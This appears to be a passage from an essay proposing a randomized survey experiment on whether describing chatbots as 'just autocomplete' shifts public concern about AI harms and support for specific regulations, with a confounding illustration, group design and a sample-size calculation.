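A quicker approach would be to ask people whether they think AI is overhyped and whether they want more regulation, then compare the answers. No 2026 poll appears to have published that comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that people in both parties believe the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the same survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 19% expected it to be good for the economy and 17% for mental health.

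These answers don't show how capable people think AI is. Someone who expects it to damage the economy would count as a pessimist whether they think it will do people's jobs well or think companies will waste money on software that doesn't work.

Even a poll that asked the right questions would be easy to misread. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, half dislike government rules in general. Of that half, 60% call AI overhyped and 30% want it regulated. Of the other half, 30% call it overhyped and 70% want it regulated. Within each half, the two opinions are unrelated. In the whole sample, 43% of those who call AI overhyped want regulation, compared with 55% of the rest. Nobody's view of AI affected their view of regulation in this example, but a pollster who saw only the combined figures could take them as strong support for the underregulation argument.

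Many of the critics who think least of language models also distrust the companies that sell them and want stricter rules. A sample with enough of these critics would make it look as if a low opinion of the models causes support for regulation. Opposition to a law could also come first, with people then saying that AI is overhyped because it is a convenient argument. Adjusting for party and age would help, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

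### An experiment that would settle it

Random assignment removes these problems. Four groups would be enough, each reading a page of text of about the same length:

| Group | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Which companies sell chatbots and what they cost |
| Mechanism | An accurate explanation of next-token prediction |
| Dismissive | The same explanation, followed by the claim that chatbots are therefore just autocomplete and can't do much |
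| Capable | The same explanation, followed by an accurate account of what current models can do |

Comparing the mechanism group with the comparison group would show how being told about next-token prediction alone affects people's opinions. Comparing the dismissive group with the mechanism group would isolate the effect of the further claim about performance, which is what worries Bowman and others. The capable group would show whether correcting that claim raises concern.

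Participants would then rate how worried they are about several specific harms. Some should come from error, such as a chatbot telling a landlord that an applicant has a criminal record she doesn't have, or giving a patient the wrong dose. Others should come from competence, such as scam e-mails that look exactly like a bank's, or a teenager who can't stop talking to a companion bot. For each kind, participants would say whether they support a particular rule, such as compulsory accuracy tests or limits on companion features for children, because a general question about "regulating AI" would miss a shift in support from one kind of rule to the other. To test the accountability argument, they should also divide 100 points of blame for each harm between the company, the user and the AI itself.

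The most informative single number for each person is *D* = *C* − *E*, where *C* is their average concern about harms from competence and *E* is their average concern about harms from error. If calling a model "just autocomplete" redirects attention without reducing it, *D* should fall while total concern stays about the same. If it reduces attention, total concern should fall as well.

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth finding:

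$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

*d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, *α* is the accepted risk of a false alarm in each comparison, and 1 − *β* is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. An effect of *d* = 0.1 is small, but on a question that divides people evenly it corresponds to a fall in support from 50% to about 46%, which can decide a close vote. Three planned comparisons share a 5% risk of a false alarm, so *α* is about 0.017 and its *z* value is 2.39. For a 90% chance of detection, the other *z* value is 1.28. The formula gives about 2,700 people per group, or 10,800 in all, which happens to be the number Hoes and Gilardi surveyed.

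The same figure works for *D* if the two kinds of worry have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, because the gap then has the same standard deviation as either rating. A weaker correlation would require more people. Chen and colleagues planned for at least 90 people per group in their first study, which was enough to find an effect five times as large.

Hou and colleagues excluded about 9% of their responses because people hadn't read carefully enough, so researchers running the proposed survey should recruit nearly 12,000 people. At the $15 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a ten-minute survey of that size would cost about $30,000 in participant payments. Langer, Inie, Hou, Chen and their colleagues all recruited through Prolific, as did Hoes and Gilardi. Prolific is a website where people take part in studies for money, and its users are probably more comfortable with technology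 than most voters, so it would be worth paying more for a random sample of the population.

A study this large would have a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations on each comparison. If the dismissive text had no measurable effect, that would rule out a large immediate effect on public opinion, but not a gradual effect from hearing the phrase for years.

Following people up a month later would help with that, but the dismissive text misinforms people about what current models can do. The researchers would be ethically obliged to correct it at the end of the session, and the correction would spoil the follow-up. They could instead follow up only the groups that had read accurate texts, or make the dismissive text a clearly labelled opinion article like those people already see in newspapers.
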